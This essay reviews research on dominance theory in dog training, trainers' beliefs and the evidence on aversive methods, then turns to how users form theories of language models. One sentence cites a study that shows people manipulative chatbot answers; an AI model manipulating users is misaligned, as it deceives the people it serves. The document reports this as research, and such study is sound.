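Bradshaw, Blackwell and Casey (2009), in *Dominance in domestic dogs*, observed a group of neutered male dogs that could interact freely. They found relationships between pairs of dogs but could not detect an overall hierarchy. Dog A may regularly give way to dog B, and B to C, even if the group as a whole has no single ranking. The result does not show that dogs never form hierarchies, because it comes from one group and neutered males have little reason to fight over females.

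The three researchers, then at the University of Bristol, also objected to how people used the word "dominance". Properly, it describes a relationship between two animals, and it began as a summary of which one gave way to the other. People had turned it into a trait of the individual dog, and then into a motive, so that they explained a dog's growling by saying it wanted "to be dominant".

Their alternative explanation is that the outcome of a dispute depends on what each dog has learned and how much it values the thing in dispute. Suppose Rex growls over a bone and Bella walks away. Growling has worked, so Rex is more likely to do it again, and Bella may learn to leave sooner. Before long, an observer can predict which dog will get the bone, although neither dog has any idea of rank. If Bella wants a place on the sofa more than Rex does, she may be the one who gets it.

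In later work, the Bristol group defined status as a right of access to everything, whatever its present or future value to the dog. A dog that wanted status in this sense, rather than just a particular bone, should compete even for things it has no use for.

### The defence of dominance

Schilder, Vinke and van der Borg (2014), in *Dominance in domestic dogs revisited*, replied that rank is real in dogs and that the evidence for it is "formal dominance". This means that one animal signals lower status to another, and the direction of the signal stays the same whatever the two are doing. For example, one dog may repeatedly approach another with its body lowered and lick its muzzle, while the other never does the same. If this happens when there is nothing to fight over, it seems to reflect a lasting relationship rather than a reaction to one dispute.

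Schilder and colleagues also concluded that dominance probably plays a role between dogs and people, and might help to explain some behaviour problems. They argued that human body language expressing status resembles that of dogs, so dogs may well interpret it as they would another dog's. This resemblance is weaker evidence than a signal that observers can count.

But they warned owners against asserting their rank, writing that enforcing a dominant status "may entail considerable risks and should therefore be avoided". They criticised the alpha roll, in which a person pins a dog to the floor, as dangerous to that person. They advised socialising dogs well and behaving clearly and consistently towards them.

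### The Bristol response

Bradshaw, Blackwell and Casey (2015) narrowed the disagreement in their reply, *Dominance in domestic dogs*. They accepted that researchers could use dominance to summarise who wins contests, particularly among free-living animals, and acknowledged studies of a large pack of free-ranging dogs in Rome that linked rank to leadership and breeding success. They objected to treating dominance as a trait, or as something dogs want.

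The evidence against dominance as a personality trait is fairly strong. None of the three best-validated personality questionnaires for dogs identified it as a separate dimension. In one of them, owners' ratings of "dominant" correlated with "nosey", "opportunistic", "proud" and "thorough", and the resulting scale did not correlate with how aggressive the dog was. A dog might get its way with a companion because it is more motivated, less nervous or less amiable, and it might not get its way with the next dog it meets.

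The Bristol group argued that pet dogs do not spend their lives seeking status. They cited Trisko's study of 24 neutered dogs at a day-care centre, in which only 7% of encounters between pairs involved any competition. In another study, of dogs playing, researchers could identify the dominant dog in only 19 of 55 pairs, and one very competitive dog was in 10 of those 19. These figures show that rank does not explain most of what dogs do together. They are weaker evidence on whether rank exists, because a settled rank order would also make contests rare.

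The two groups differed most over how to interpret the lowered posture and muzzle-licking. Schilder and colleagues considered it submission, and asked why else it would go in only one direction. The Bristol group thought it was an offer of friendship that had developed from the way pups beg for food. They suggested that younger animals direct it at older ones because the younger ones have more to gain from staying in the group, which would make it one-sided without any contest for rank. They thought the behaviour might never have been called submissive if zoologists had studied wild wolf families before captive packs.

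A stable hierarchy can form without its members knowing about it. Researchers have built robots that form convincing hierarchies by following simple rules for responding to each other. The Bristol group thinks that dogs need only recognise one another and remember how earlier meetings went to form one.

The Bristol group also found a contradiction in the case for rank between dogs and people. Schilder and colleagues had claimed that a dog whose rank is unclear is more likely to attack a person who is in a low posture. But if a low posture signals submission, it should give such a dog what it wants and make an attack less likely. The group added that owners often report attacks "out of the blue", but that the dog's history generally shows it had learned to fear something or was anxious in a new situation.

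Both sides opposed the alpha roll. The Bristol group called it "entirely counter-productive" and objected that it harmed the dog as well as endangering the owner. They also pointed out that clinicians already gave much the same advice about clear and consistent behaviour without mentioning dominance.

### Rank among dogs that share a home

Most of this evidence came from dogs in packs, kennels or day care. Vékony and Pongrácz (2024), in *Many faces of dominance*, studied pet dogs that lived together. They asked owners eight questions about everyday situations, such as which dog eats first, which wins fights and which licks the other's mouth. Each answer scored 1 for dominant behaviour, −1 for subordinate behaviour or 0 if the dogs did not differ, and the average was the dog's rank score.

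The researchers then tested whether the scores predicted what the dogs did. They recruited 32 pairs of dogs but had to exclude two pairs. The owner held both dogs at a starting line while an experimenter threw a squeaky ball or a food-filled toy to a point equally far from each dog. The owner then released the dogs together. Each pair did this six times.

The higher-scoring dog grabbed the toy first in 60% of trials, and the lower-scoring dog in 28%. In the remaining trials, the two dogs had equal scores or neither took the toy. The higher-scoring dog also had the toy at the end more often (57% of trials to 31%), though this result had a weaker statistical link with the overall score. No dog behaved aggressively in any trial, and when the lower-ranking dog got the toy first, the other did not try to take it by force.

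Some of the questions predicted which dog would get the toy much better than others. Dogs whose companions licked their mouths were more likely to get it, as were dogs that usually won fights and took the best food and resting places. Walking in front, barking first at strangers and defending the group did not predict which dog got the toy. Dogs that scored higher on these leadership questions grabbed it in 35% of trials and their companions in 33%. This counts against the belief that a dog walking ahead must be in charge, even when its companion is another dog.

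The mouth-licking result gives Schilder and colleagues some support. If dogs licked a companion's mouth only because it was older, age should have predicted which dog got the toy, and it did not. But the researchers measured the behaviour by asking owners a single question, and the Bristol group's learning account could also explain why the same dog keeps winning.

In a second test, owners of 20 pairs of dogs took one dog for a walk of about ten minutes and filmed how the pair greeted each other afterwards. Dogs that usually won conflicts at home, according to their owners, showed fewer submissive behaviours and more dominant ones. Three experienced trainers also scored the dogs' posture from the videos. Two trainers' scores did not correlate with the researchers' own, and the researchers abandoned their posture coding as unreliable.

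The study is hard to reconcile with the claim that rank among pet dogs is a myth. But it does not contradict the 2009 finding, because the researchers tested the dogs two at a time and could not observe a hierarchy across a larger group. It also does not show that the winners wanted rank rather than the toy. Vékony and Pongrácz themselves write that dog trainers mostly use the concept of dominance incorrectly. Neither test had a dog compete with a person, so the results do not show whether a dog that pulls on the leash is trying to take charge.

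## Why trainers kept the theory, and what they believe now

Few professional dog trainers now describe their work in terms of dominance, but many still use equipment that works through discomfort or pain. In *A Survey of the Professional Characteristics and Views of Dog Trainers*, Cavalli and Fenwick (2025) asked 706 trainers in Canada which terms they would use for their methods and which equipment they would use or recommend. The table gives the percentage who said they were likely to use each term or type of equipment.

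| Term | Likely to use it | Equipment | Likely to use or recommend it |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Positive reinforcement" | 88.5% | Food treats | 96.0% |
| "Balanced" | 38.5% | Prong collar | 30.3% |
| "Pack leader" | 10.5% | Electronic collar | 26.2% |
| "Dominance theory" | 1.7% | Choke collar | 10.9% |

A choke collar tightens around the neck when the dog pulls. A prong collar also presses metal points into the neck, and an electronic collar shocks the dog when someone presses a button on a remote.

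A trainer can use one of these collars without believing in rank, or ever having believed in it. Of the trainers, 214 were likely to use prong collars, but at most 86 were likely to use either "pack leader" or "dominance theory", so at least 128 of the likely prong-collar users were not likely to use either term. Trainers such as Blanche Saunders had other reasons for using force.

Some trainers may think that owners must outrank their dogs but avoid the phrase "dominance theory" because it puts customers off. Six times as many trainers were willing to say "pack leader" as "dominance theory", though the two express much the same idea. Cavalli and Fenwick also asked about beliefs, but left those answers for a separate publication.

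The survey probably understates the use of both the collars and the terms. Fenwick works for an animal welfare charity that accredits reward-based trainers, and the researchers warn that this may have kept trainers with opposing views away. No balanced trainer commented on the draft questions, and some respondents complained that the questions were biased against balanced training.

For *Professional dog trainers' perspectives on training methods* (2026), DeLeeuw and Williams interviewed 35 American trainers at length. Eighteen used mixed methods and 17 used reward-based methods, and 14 of those 17 had given up aversive methods. Both groups rejected the alpha roll, which the Monks of New Skete had popularised and later withdrawn. One mixed-methods trainer swore about it and added, "Forcing a dog into submission, I don't believe in that."

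Another mixed-methods trainer still followed a pack-leadership model and said that seeing other approaches had only increased their confidence in it. This was one trainer out of 35, but the sample was not typical of the trade. The researchers drew names at random from the directories of three professional organisations and interviewed those who were eligible and willing. Trainers who join such organisations are probably more likely than others to have heard that the alpha wolf theory is outdated, and to know that an interviewer might disapprove of pinning dogs to the floor.

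### Owners, veterinarians and online audiences

Most owners never hire a trainer, so the theory could be rare among trainers and still common among owners. Johnson and Wynne (2024), in *Training Methods Used by Dog Guardians in the United States*, surveyed nearly 800 Arizona State University students whose households had dogs. Only 5% had turned to a trainer about a behaviour problem, while 60% would ask friends or family or look online.

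When Johnson and Wynne asked general questions, most of the students said they used rewards. When they asked about specific problems such as barking or pulling on the leash, 57% said they would use a verbal or physical correction. Answers about sources of advice also differed. Over 30% of the students said in general that they would consult a veterinarian, but when they described what they did about particular problems, they named a veterinarian as the source only 3.5% of the time. Surveys with only general questions may therefore miss much of what people do.

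Few of the students used books or television for advice, but those who did most often named Cesar Millan's books and *Dog Whisperer*. This is weak evidence about belief in rank, because someone can shout at a barking dog without having any theory about it. *Dominance in dogs as rated by owners corresponds to ethologically valid markers* is more relevant, noting in its introduction that people often call a dog "dominant" when it misbehaves, such as by jumping up at its owner, and that popular media have encouraged this.

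Reward-based trainers and balanced trainers, who mix methods, have online audiences of similar size. DeLeeuw and Williams report that the balanced trainers Millan and the Dog Daddy and the reward-based trainer Zak George each have three to four million YouTube subscribers. Subscriber counts don't measure belief, and some subscribers may watch in order to disagree.

The evidence about veterinary staff is better. Shalvey, McCorry and Hanlon (2019), in *Exploring the understanding of best practice approaches to common dog behaviour problems*, asked 84 veterinarians and 133 veterinary nurses in Ireland to judge advice given in short fictional scenes. In one scene, a collie cross snaps at a vet. The vet recommends a trainer who will "set her straight" and tells the owner that "she needs to learn you're in charge". The researchers considered this bad advice, but 27% of the veterinarians and 36%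 of the nurses thought it was likely to produce the best outcome for the dog.

Some of these respondents may not have recognised the theory. The scene never mentions dominance or packs, and several respondents said they would need to know more about the trainer. But someone who recommends such a trainer passes the theory on even if they don't recognise it.

The Irish survey also provides a rough test of whether teaching the correction helps. In 2010 the veterinary school at University College Dublin began teaching the critique of dominance that Bradshaw, Blackwell and Casey had published the year before, and the first students taught it graduated in 2013. Veterinarians who had graduated since then were more sceptical of electric boundary fences than earlier graduates were, but the researchers report no significant difference in how the two groups judged the advice about Lulu. The test is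 weak because only 28 of the veterinarians had graduated since 2013, and some of them may have studied elsewhere.

### Why corrections seem to confirm the theory

Punishment can stop a behaviour quickly. *Comparison of the Efficacy and Welfare of Different Training Methods* (Johnson and Wynne, 2024) reports a trial in which electric shocks stopped dogs from chasing a lure within one or two short sessions. A trainer who believes in rank can count each success as confirmation, even though other explanations predict it too.

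The trainer is also learning, through negative reinforcement. If a dog stops barking when its trainer jerks the leash, the end of the noise makes the trainer more likely to jerk it next time. Any harm to the dog may appear only later, or when somebody else is holding the leash.

A correction can also seem to work when it has done nothing, because an unusually bad or good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one, whatever anyone does in between. This is called regression to the mean.

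Suppose a trainer gives a dog's behaviour a score each day. The scores follow a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds fall between 40 and 60. One day's score doesn't influence the next. The trainer corrects the dog only after a score below 35, which happens about one day in 15, and the corrections have no effect.

The scores on those bad days average about 31. The next day is like any other, so its score averages 50, and the dog appears to have improved by 19 points. Scores below 35 make up the worst 6.7% of days. On average, half of those days, or about 3.3% of all days, are worse than a given day in the group. The next day therefore has only about a 3.3% chance of being worse, so the dog does better on the day after a correction about 97% of the time.

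Now suppose the trainer praises the dog only after scores above 65. Scores on those days average about 69, scores on the following days average 50, and the dog does worse about 97% of the time. The trainer has repeatedly seen the dog improve after corrections and do worse after praise, although neither affected its scores.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described this mistake among flight instructors in the 1970s. The instructors had noticed that trainees usually did worse after praise for an exceptionally good landing and better after harsh criticism of a bad one. They concluded that criticism helps people learn and praise does not, but regression to the mean would have produced the same pattern by itself.

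A real dog's scores are correlated from one day to the next, since a dog that is ill or frightened today may still be so tomorrow. This weakens the effect but does not remove it. If the correlation is 0.5, the score on the day after a correction averages about 40 instead of 50, and it is still better than the bad day's score about 86% of the time.

The trainer could find out whether corrections help by tossing a coin after each bad day and correcting the dog only on heads. If a correction added 5 points, the scores would average 55 after corrected days and 50 after uncorrected ones. A trainer who corrects the dog after every bad day would see a rise of 24 points and could not tell that 19 of them would have come anyway.

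The same problem can affect research. Johnson and Wynne describe an experiment in which Christiansen and colleagues let 114 pet dogs meet loose sheep and shocked the 14 that came within a metre or two. A year later, the shocked dogs had become less likely to chase sheep. The other dogs had also lost interest, but not as much. Because the researchers shocked only the dogs that had gone closest, some of the shocked dogs' larger improvement could be regression to the mean.

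It is hard to know how much of trainers' confidence in corrections comes from regression to the mean, because corrections can also have real effects. Trainers see the two mixed together in daily work, and both make them more confident.

### What happens when a correction fails

Corrections sometimes fail or make a dog worse. Many of the mixed-methods trainers whom DeLeeuw and Williams interviewed blamed this on the person using the method rather than treating it as evidence against the method. They said harm came mainly from unskilled people misusing equipment, and one had seen prong collars misused more than anything else.

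This is partly true. Schalke and colleagues, whose experiment Johnson and Wynne summarise, gave strong electric shocks to three groups of laboratory beagles. Levels of cortisol, a hormone linked to stress, rose most in the dogs shocked at arbitrary moments and least in those shocked whenever they went for a simulated prey animal, presumably because these dogs could learn how to avoid the shock. A handler with bad timing may therefore cause more stress than a skilled one using the same collar.

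But blaming the handler can also protect a method from any possible evidence. A trainer can credit the method when a correction works and blame the handler's timing or lack of force when it fails. To avoid this, the trainer would have to say beforehand what counts as correct use, and then count failures that meet that description against the method. The same rule should apply to rewards, since a reward-based trainer can always blame a failure on dull treats or hurried training.

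Trainers usually don't see their own failures, because dissatisfied clients go to someone else. In the Canadian survey, both reward-based and mixed-methods trainers commented that they were seeing more dogs with problems that a previous trainer had caused or worsened, so each group sees the other's failures.

### Mentors, papers and licences

The two groups of American trainers trusted different people. Reward-based trainers mostly named authorities known in the study of animal learning and behaviour, such as Karen Pryor and Patricia McConnell. Mixed-methods trainers more often named working trainers, such as Michael Ellis. Cesar Millan came up less often, and some of them disputed his methods.

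Students have good reason to trust an experienced trainer, who has handled hundreds of dogs and can show them what to do with a difficult one. But a trainer can pass on a theory along with a useful skill, and the students' success with the skill will seem to support the theory.

Mixed-methods trainers also used research, but those who cited studies often chose ones with no reward-based comparison group. One trainer described a study in New Zealand, where handlers use electric shocks to teach hunting dogs to avoid endangered kiwis. The trainer said the shocks stopped 1,156 dogs from chasing the birds, and that by the fifth year none of them chased anything.

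The number matches a study of the training records of 1,156 dogs, which Johnson and Wynne also summarise. The study found the method effective, since 89% of the dogs needed only one shock in their first session. But the trainers used stuffed or frozen kiwis, and the dogs' aversion was weaker three years after training. By the time of the interview, the result had been retold as a perfect one with live birds.

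Research does reach trainers in other ways. One trainer told DeLeeuw and Williams that a dog's "guilty look" shows stress and isn't evidence of a misdeed. This roughly matches the 2009 experiment, in which dogs gave the look in response to scolding, whether or not they had disobeyed.

Neither Canada nor the United States requires dog trainers to have a licence, so nobody has to read any research to become one. A third of the Canadian trainers had taught themselves, from books, videos, short courses or their own dogs. The rest had taken a wide variety of courses, and respondents named 138 training programmes and 39 certificates from examining bodies. No authority can make trainers learn that zoologists have changed their minds about wolves, or stop them from teaching the old theory.

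Trainers' methods are related to their education. All 17 reward-based trainers in the American sample were certified by an independent body, compared with seven of the 18 who used mixed methods. The courses may have changed what trainers thought, or trainers may have chosen courses that fit what they already thought.

Licensing alone might not end the theory. Veterinarians are licensed, yet more than a quarter of those in the Irish survey approved of sending Lulu to a trainer who would show her who was in charge. Licensing would help only if trainers had to learn about the subject first. Canadian trainers who opposed regulation were more likely than others to use the term "pack leader", so the trainers who most need the lessons may be the hardest to enrol.

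### When a method becomes an identity

Trainers' disagreements about methods are partly moral. Reward-based trainers tended to tell DeLeeuw and Williams that it is wrong to cause fear or pain on purpose. Mixed-methods trainers more often weighed a dog's discomfort against results such as the dog being able to run off the leash or stay with its family. A trainer can hold either view regardless of what they believe about wolves.

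Owners' training methods also varied with their ethical views in *Dog Owners' Use of Training Methods*, a survey of 500 American owners by Weber, Lund and colleagues (2026). Those with a more human-centred view of ethics used more physical correction and less reward-based training. Those who most strongly supported animal rights or animal protection used less physical correction. The survey cannot show whether owners chose methods to fit their ethics or adopted views that justified what they already did.

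Several mixed-methods trainers said that people online had called them abusive, and one compared the two camps to Republicans and Democrats. A trainer who admits that an old explanation was wrong may therefore seem to be admitting to years of cruelty. Giving up the explanation also means joining their accusers, which makes it harder to do.

Even so, fifteen of the 18 mixed-methods trainers said they were committed to refining their methods, and one often discussed with a close friend in the other camp how to bring the two sides together. The interviews suggest that identity makes change harder, but we can't tell from them how often it prevents change.

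### The evidence on aversive methods

Whether aversive methods work, whether they harm dogs and whether dogs want rank are separate questions. Schilder and van der Borg, who both defended dominance in 2014, had reported in 2004 that electronic collars hurt dogs. According to Johnson and Wynne's summary of the 2004 study, 32 police and other working dogs received a total of 107 shocks during training. Dogs lowered their ears, yelped and licked their lips, and a few snapped at their handlers. Dogs used to shocks also seemed more stressed than other dogs in a park where no training had taken place.

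AVSAB, an American society of veterinarians who specialise in behaviour, recommends rewards for all dog training in its *Position Statement on Humane Dog Training* (2021), which finds "no evidence that aversive training is necessary". Most studies link aversive methods to worse welfare. In studies of various designs, dogs trained aversively have shown more signs of stress and avoidance, learned a new task less well and behaved more pessimistically in tests of what they expect to happen.

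Confrontation can also be dangerous for people. As Shalvey and colleagues report, the *Survey of the Use and Outcome of Confrontational and Non-Confrontational Training Methods* found that dogs often responded aggressively when their owners used techniques such as the alpha roll. The owners had come to a veterinary behaviour service because their dogs already had problems, so the survey shows that confrontation is risky with such dogs, but it doesn't show how often confrontation would provoke an ordinary pet.

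Mixed-methods trainers object that much of this research relies on surveys, and they have a point. If a survey finds that dogs trained with punishment are more aggressive, the punishment may have caused the aggression, or the owners may have turned to punishment because the dogs were already aggressive. *The use of electronic collars for training domestic dogs*, an earlier survey of owners, found that those who used rewards to stop a dog from chasing or running off were more likely to report success. Its discussion acknowledges that the reward users may have been better trainers, had easier dogs or counted success differently.

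Some of the trainers' other objections are weaker. One trainer dismissed studies that count any sign of stress against a method, arguing that stress can be useful and that researchers had not measured how much there was. Asking for better measurement is reasonable, but this trainer also said they would never see stress as unproductive, so no amount of measured stress could count against a method in their view.

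Experiments can avoid some of these problems. *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars* (China, Mills and Cooper, 2020) compared three groups of 21 dogs, most of which needed to learn to come when called. Trainers nominated by collar manufacturers used electronic collars with one group and trained a second group without them. Other trainers, who relied mainly on rewards, taught the third. The reward group responded faster to "come" and "sit" and needed fewer commands.

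Cooper, Cracknell and colleagues had already reported on the same dogs' welfare in *The Welfare Consequences and Efficacy of Training Pet Dogs* (2014). Dogs in the collar group yawned more and moved suddenly away from the trainer more often than dogs in the reward group. The hormone results were less clear. Cortisol in saliva was highest in the reward group, and cortisol in urine did not differ between the groups.

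Sargisson and McLean (2021), in a commentary on *Efficacy of Dog Training With and Without Remote Electronic Collars*, argued that the conclusions went far beyond the results. The reward group had different trainers and worked at a different time and place, so the groups differed in more than training method. The researchers had not measured the dogs' behaviour before training, and the dogs were already obedient in the first sessions. An experiment on coming when called is also weak evidence about a dog already chasing a sheep, the situation in which trainers most often defend the collar.

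The Lincoln researchers replied in a *Response* that the evidence for using collars on such dogs also had gaps. The kiwi studies did not show whether dogs that avoid a stuffed bird will avoid a live one, and they did not compare shocks with any gentler method.

### An electronic collar against food

Johnson and Wynne designed their 2024 trial to answer some of these criticisms. The same two trainers worked with every dog, and all the dogs wore collars, whether or not anyone switched them on. DeLeeuw and Williams call it the only published randomised controlled trial on the subject.

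Of the 30 dogs brought to a training ground in Florida, the 19 that reliably chased a lure, a fast-moving piece of plastic, took part. In the collar group, a trainer said "banana" and gave a shock when a dog reached the lure. The dogs in the other two groups first had a 20-minute session to learn that "banana" meant a treat. In the second group, the trainer then said "banana" when a dog ran towards the lure and dropped a treat into a bowl at the starting point. The third group had the same food training but began with the lure standing still.

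The dogs in the collar group soon stopped chasing. On the last day, all six still in the group passed three tests in the same arena, with no shocks or treats. In a fourth test, with a new lure in a new place, four of the six passed according to the paper's results section, but only two according to its abstract. The 11 dogs in the food groups failed every test.

Every dog in the collar group yelped when shocked. Johnson and Wynne saw no other clear signs of distress, but the dogs were moving too fast for them to record subtle ones, such as lip-licking or ear position. Only nine of the 19 dogs provided a stool sample every day for measuring cortisol, too few to draw a conclusion. The researchers did not follow the dogs after the trial ended.

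The result is good evidence that skilled trainers can use shocks to stop a dog from chasing within days. It is much weaker evidence that rewards cannot, because the food training was brief and may not have been very good. Dogs in the food groups had one fewer session with the lure, and nobody checked whether they valued the treats as much as the chase. Three of the six dogs in the third group came back at the word "banana" while the lure was not moving, which suggests that slower training might have worked. Both trainers also used electronic collars in their normal work.

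Two of the original eight dogs in the collar group were excluded because they needed more than the 20 shocks that the university's ethics committee allowed. Johnson and Wynne write that including them would not have changed the conclusions, but the exclusions suggest that the number of shocks needed varies a good deal from dog to dog.

*What evidence can validate a dog training method?* (Bastos, Warren and Krupenye, 2024) questioned the trial's training protocols and its conclusion that the collars did little harm to welfare. It noted that the food groups never learned anything to do instead of chasing. Reward-based trainers usually teach a replacement behaviour, so the trial may not have tested their method at its best.

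The trial therefore does not overturn AVSAB's statement that aversive training is unnecessary, but it makes the question harder for chasing. A dog that chases cars or sheep may die before slower training works. Reward-based trainers' answer is to keep such a dog on a long leash, and one told DeLeeuw and Williams that a 50-foot leash lets a dog explore safely. A mixed-methods trainer would reply that the aim was to let the dog run free. Their disagreement is then about what a dog's life should be like.

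None of this supports dominance theory. In the third test, the owner and trainer left the dog alone in the arena, and all six dogs in the collar group still did not chase the lure. We would expect this if they had learned that the lure hurts. If a believer in dominance theory replied that a well-led dog obeys even when its leader is absent, the theory would predict the same behaviour whether or not anyone was in charge.

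### What changed trainers' minds

Fourteen of the reward-based trainers DeLeeuw and Williams interviewed had once used aversive methods on purpose. About two-thirds of them said they began to have doubts when they saw dogs become distressed, frightened or reactive. Some dogs had shut down or turned aggressive, and the trainers asked themselves whether this was what they wanted from their work.

Many had also attended a workshop, studied how animals learn or met someone who worked differently. One was working with a well-regarded but very punitive trainer when they met another who used no force, and said, "I honestly didn't know that that was possible." Seeing a dog in distress can give a trainer a reason to stop, but a trainer who knows of no other method may continue.

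Of the trainers who encountered reward-based methods in this way, 58% changed at once. The others changed gradually, as they learned more and saw steadier behaviour in the dogs. Some added that rewards could take more time and patience.

These are trainers' memories of why they changed, and they leave out everyone who had the same experience and didn't change. To learn how often distress changes a trainer's mind, researchers would have to follow trainers over time. Still, none of the reasons DeLeeuw and Williams report for giving up aversive methods involves wolves. Mech's correction may have helped to discredit the theory, but these trainers changed their technique because of dogs and people they had met.

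Eight of the 18 mixed-methods trainers had started with corrections and come to rely more on rewards, keeping aversive methods for limited uses. Another five had gradually refined a mixture of rewards and corrections.

The remaining five, or 28%, had started with rewards and added aversive methods later. One had begun to recommend prong collars for clients who were not strong enough to hold their dogs and might otherwise have had to give them up. She said that what she had learned in school was not always practical for clients with limited time and other constraints. The trainers in this group said aversive methods brought better results and were good for the dogs' welfare. DeLeeuw and Williams do not report that any of them mentioned rank.

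## How users and developers form theories of language models

A new dog trainer can learn a theory from a mentor who has held it for decades. When ChatGPT came out in late 2022, its users had no such mentors, so they made up their own theories or borrowed them from things they already knew. Researchers could study these theories as they formed, whereas historians of dominance theory rely mostly on old manuals and people's memories.

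*Into the black box* (Li, Kim and Lou, 2026) analysed focus-group discussions in which people without technical training explained how chatbots work. The participants had built their theories by interpreting terms such as "machine learning", drawing conclusions from their own conversations with chatbots, and comparing chatbots to familiar objects. Terms can easily mislead; "machine learning", for example, might suggest that a chatbot learns from each conversation, although its weights stay fixed. The theories covered where a chatbot's knowledge comes from, what the chatbot is like and what to expect of it, and they influenced how the participants used it.

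Focus groups can reveal which theories exist, but not how common they are. Participants hear one another's ideas, and some may work out a theory only because a researcher asks for one, as Bill did when Kempton asked about his parents' furnace.

### Borrowing from people and from older software

Designers of ordinary software usually give users a metaphor for how it works, such as a desktop or a clipboard. *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning* (Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues, 2024) argues that users of language models lack a comparable guide, and notes that one proposed solution is to treat the model as if it were human.

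Treating a model like a colleague often works, since a request that is clear to a colleague is usually clear to a model too. But it can go badly wrong. *User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Alves and colleagues, 2025) describes a user whose chatbot said that a task would take several weeks. The user came back weeks later and asked how it was going. A colleague would have been working all that time, but the chatbot had done nothing since its last reply.

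The words people use are, alone, weak evidence of the theory they hold, as with Kempton's farmer and his furnace. People interviewed in the United States and India for CNTI's *Where Information Comes From* had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information, so they used words such as "thinking". Whom people blame is perhaps better evidence. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) showed 34 people pairs of chatbot answers, one manipulative and one neutral, and asked who was responsible for the manipulation. Some participants blamed the company or the user, but others blamed the model.

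Many people think chatbots work like older kinds of software. *How do people think AI works?* (Mishra, 2026) discusses an American poll about what a chatbot does when someone asks it a question. In the poll, 45% thought it looked up the exact answer in a database, 21% thought it followed a script of prewritten responses, and 6% thought a person wrote each answer. Only 28% chose the correct option, that it predicts which words should come next from patterns it has learned. Regular users did no better, at 27%. Some respondents may have guessed, but the two most common wrong answers are reasonable descriptions of a search engine and an old customer-service chatbot.

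Programmers also base their theories of language models on other software. O'Brien and colleagues mention one who thought that GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, ignored comments in the code. The software that turns code into a running program does ignore comments, but a language model can use them like any other text. O'Brien and colleagues also cite a study in which students were alarmed to get different programs from the same prompt. A database would have returned the same program each time, so this observation could have led the students to a better theory.

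Users and developers also get ideas about language models from companies and journalists. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) tested the effects of messages that presented language models as companions, machines or tools. Only the companion message changed which mental capacities people attributed to the models, though the machine and tool messages affected people's trust in the models and feelings towards them. If this holds more generally, a company that markets a chatbot as a friend can't easily undo the effect by also calling it a tool.

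### What programmers expected of one chatbot

At a workshop in Copenhagen in November 2024, about 45 software-engineering researchers described misunderstandings they had seen among programmers. O'Brien and colleagues organised these into a catalogue, added others from published studies, and looked for them in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. The conversations were with a free chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. It could not search the web, open files, run code or remember earlier conversations, so O'Brien and colleagues could tell when a user was asking for something impossible.

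Two of the researchers read 500 randomly chosen conversations that contained Python code. They set aside 92 that were mostly not in English or not about Python. In 50 of the remaining 408, or about 12%, at least two researchers agreed that the user might have a misconception.

In 20 of the 50 conversations, the user seemed to expect the chatbot to have web access, for instance by giving it a link to some data. In 14, the user asked for work that would require running the program, such as removing every error. Four users asked the chatbot to run a program or give its output, and four referred to an earlier conversation as if the chatbot could see it.

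These are mistakes about what a particular product can do. The catalogue also included mistakes about language models in general, such as the belief that more information in a prompt always improves the answer, but the researchers found no strong evidence of these in the conversations. They may be harder to see. For example, one user who pasted in more than 6,000 words might have held that belief, or might just have thought all the words were relevant.

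It can be hard to tell from a prompt what a user believes about a chatbot. One user asked for a program to predict who survived the Titanic and linked to a well-known passenger dataset. The researchers counted this as a misconception because the chatbot could not open the link, but they were confident that the model had been trained on the dataset, and the user may have assumed the same. Similarly, a user who writes "Remove all errors from this program" may think the chatbot will run the code, or may have found that demanding requests get better results.

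Three other researchers labelled 29 of the conversations and were more reluctant to call something a misconception. Their agreement with the original labels scored between 0.43 and 0.50, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Researchers usually want at least 0.67, so the counts are only a rough guide.

Some of these expectations were wrong about WildChat's chatbot but right about similar-looking ones. In 2023 OpenAI let paying ChatGPT users choose to have GPT-4 run Python code, and later turned this on by default. Because a chatbot can gain an ability overnight, a user's mistaken theory about it can become correct without the user learning anything. Wolves, by contrast, behaved much the same before and after Mech corrected his account of them.

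### From one success to a shared rule

In *Why Johnny Can't Prompt* (2023), Zamfirescu-Pereira, Wong and colleagues asked people who were not AI experts to design a chatbot by writing prompts. The participants had a tool for comparing prompts systematically, but mostly tried ideas as they came up. They generalised too readily from what they saw and expected the model to take instructions as a person would. The study used GPT-3, which was much harder to instruct than current models, so it is now better evidence of how people form theories than of which prompts work.

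Chance can make a useless addition to a prompt look good to many people at once. Suppose 1,000 people ask a model a question it answers correctly 60% of the time, so about 400 get a wrong answer. Those 400 have all heard that adding a certain sentence helps, so they add it and ask again in a new conversation. If the sentence has no effect, about 240 of them will now get the right answer, and the sentence will seem to them to have worked.

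The other 600 got the right answer the first time and had no reason to try the sentence, so nobody sees a right answer turn wrong after using it. Users try the sentence only when the result can't get worse and may well get better, just as the trainer corrects a dog only after its worst days. If the 240 who got a right answer on the second try are also more likely to post about it than the 160 who got another wrong one, readers will see mostly successes.

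A rule about wording is also easier to pass on than the reason a prompt worked, which may be specific to one problem. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2025) investigated two possible reasons why language models often fail to write the code that beginning students ask for: the students might have lacked the technical vocabulary, or they might not have realised how much information the model needed. The information turned out to matter more than the wording. But anyone can copy a sentence that supposedly improves every answer, whereas advice such as "say what the program should do when the list is empty" helps only people with a similar program.

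In *Don't worry about formalities*, Gunderson (2025) followed a prompt that spread on the social network X. On 11 February 2025, a user posted advice from Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, on how to dance to electronic music. Many replies were about how the user had got such an unusual answer. Others recognised the style of the "eigenprompt", a set of standing instructions that @eigenrobot had posted in three versions during 2024. The original poster confirmed this and linked to the October version, which had 7,700 bookmarks, while the other two had about 3,300 each. People tried the prompt on different models, changed it to suit themselves and posted the results for others to copy.

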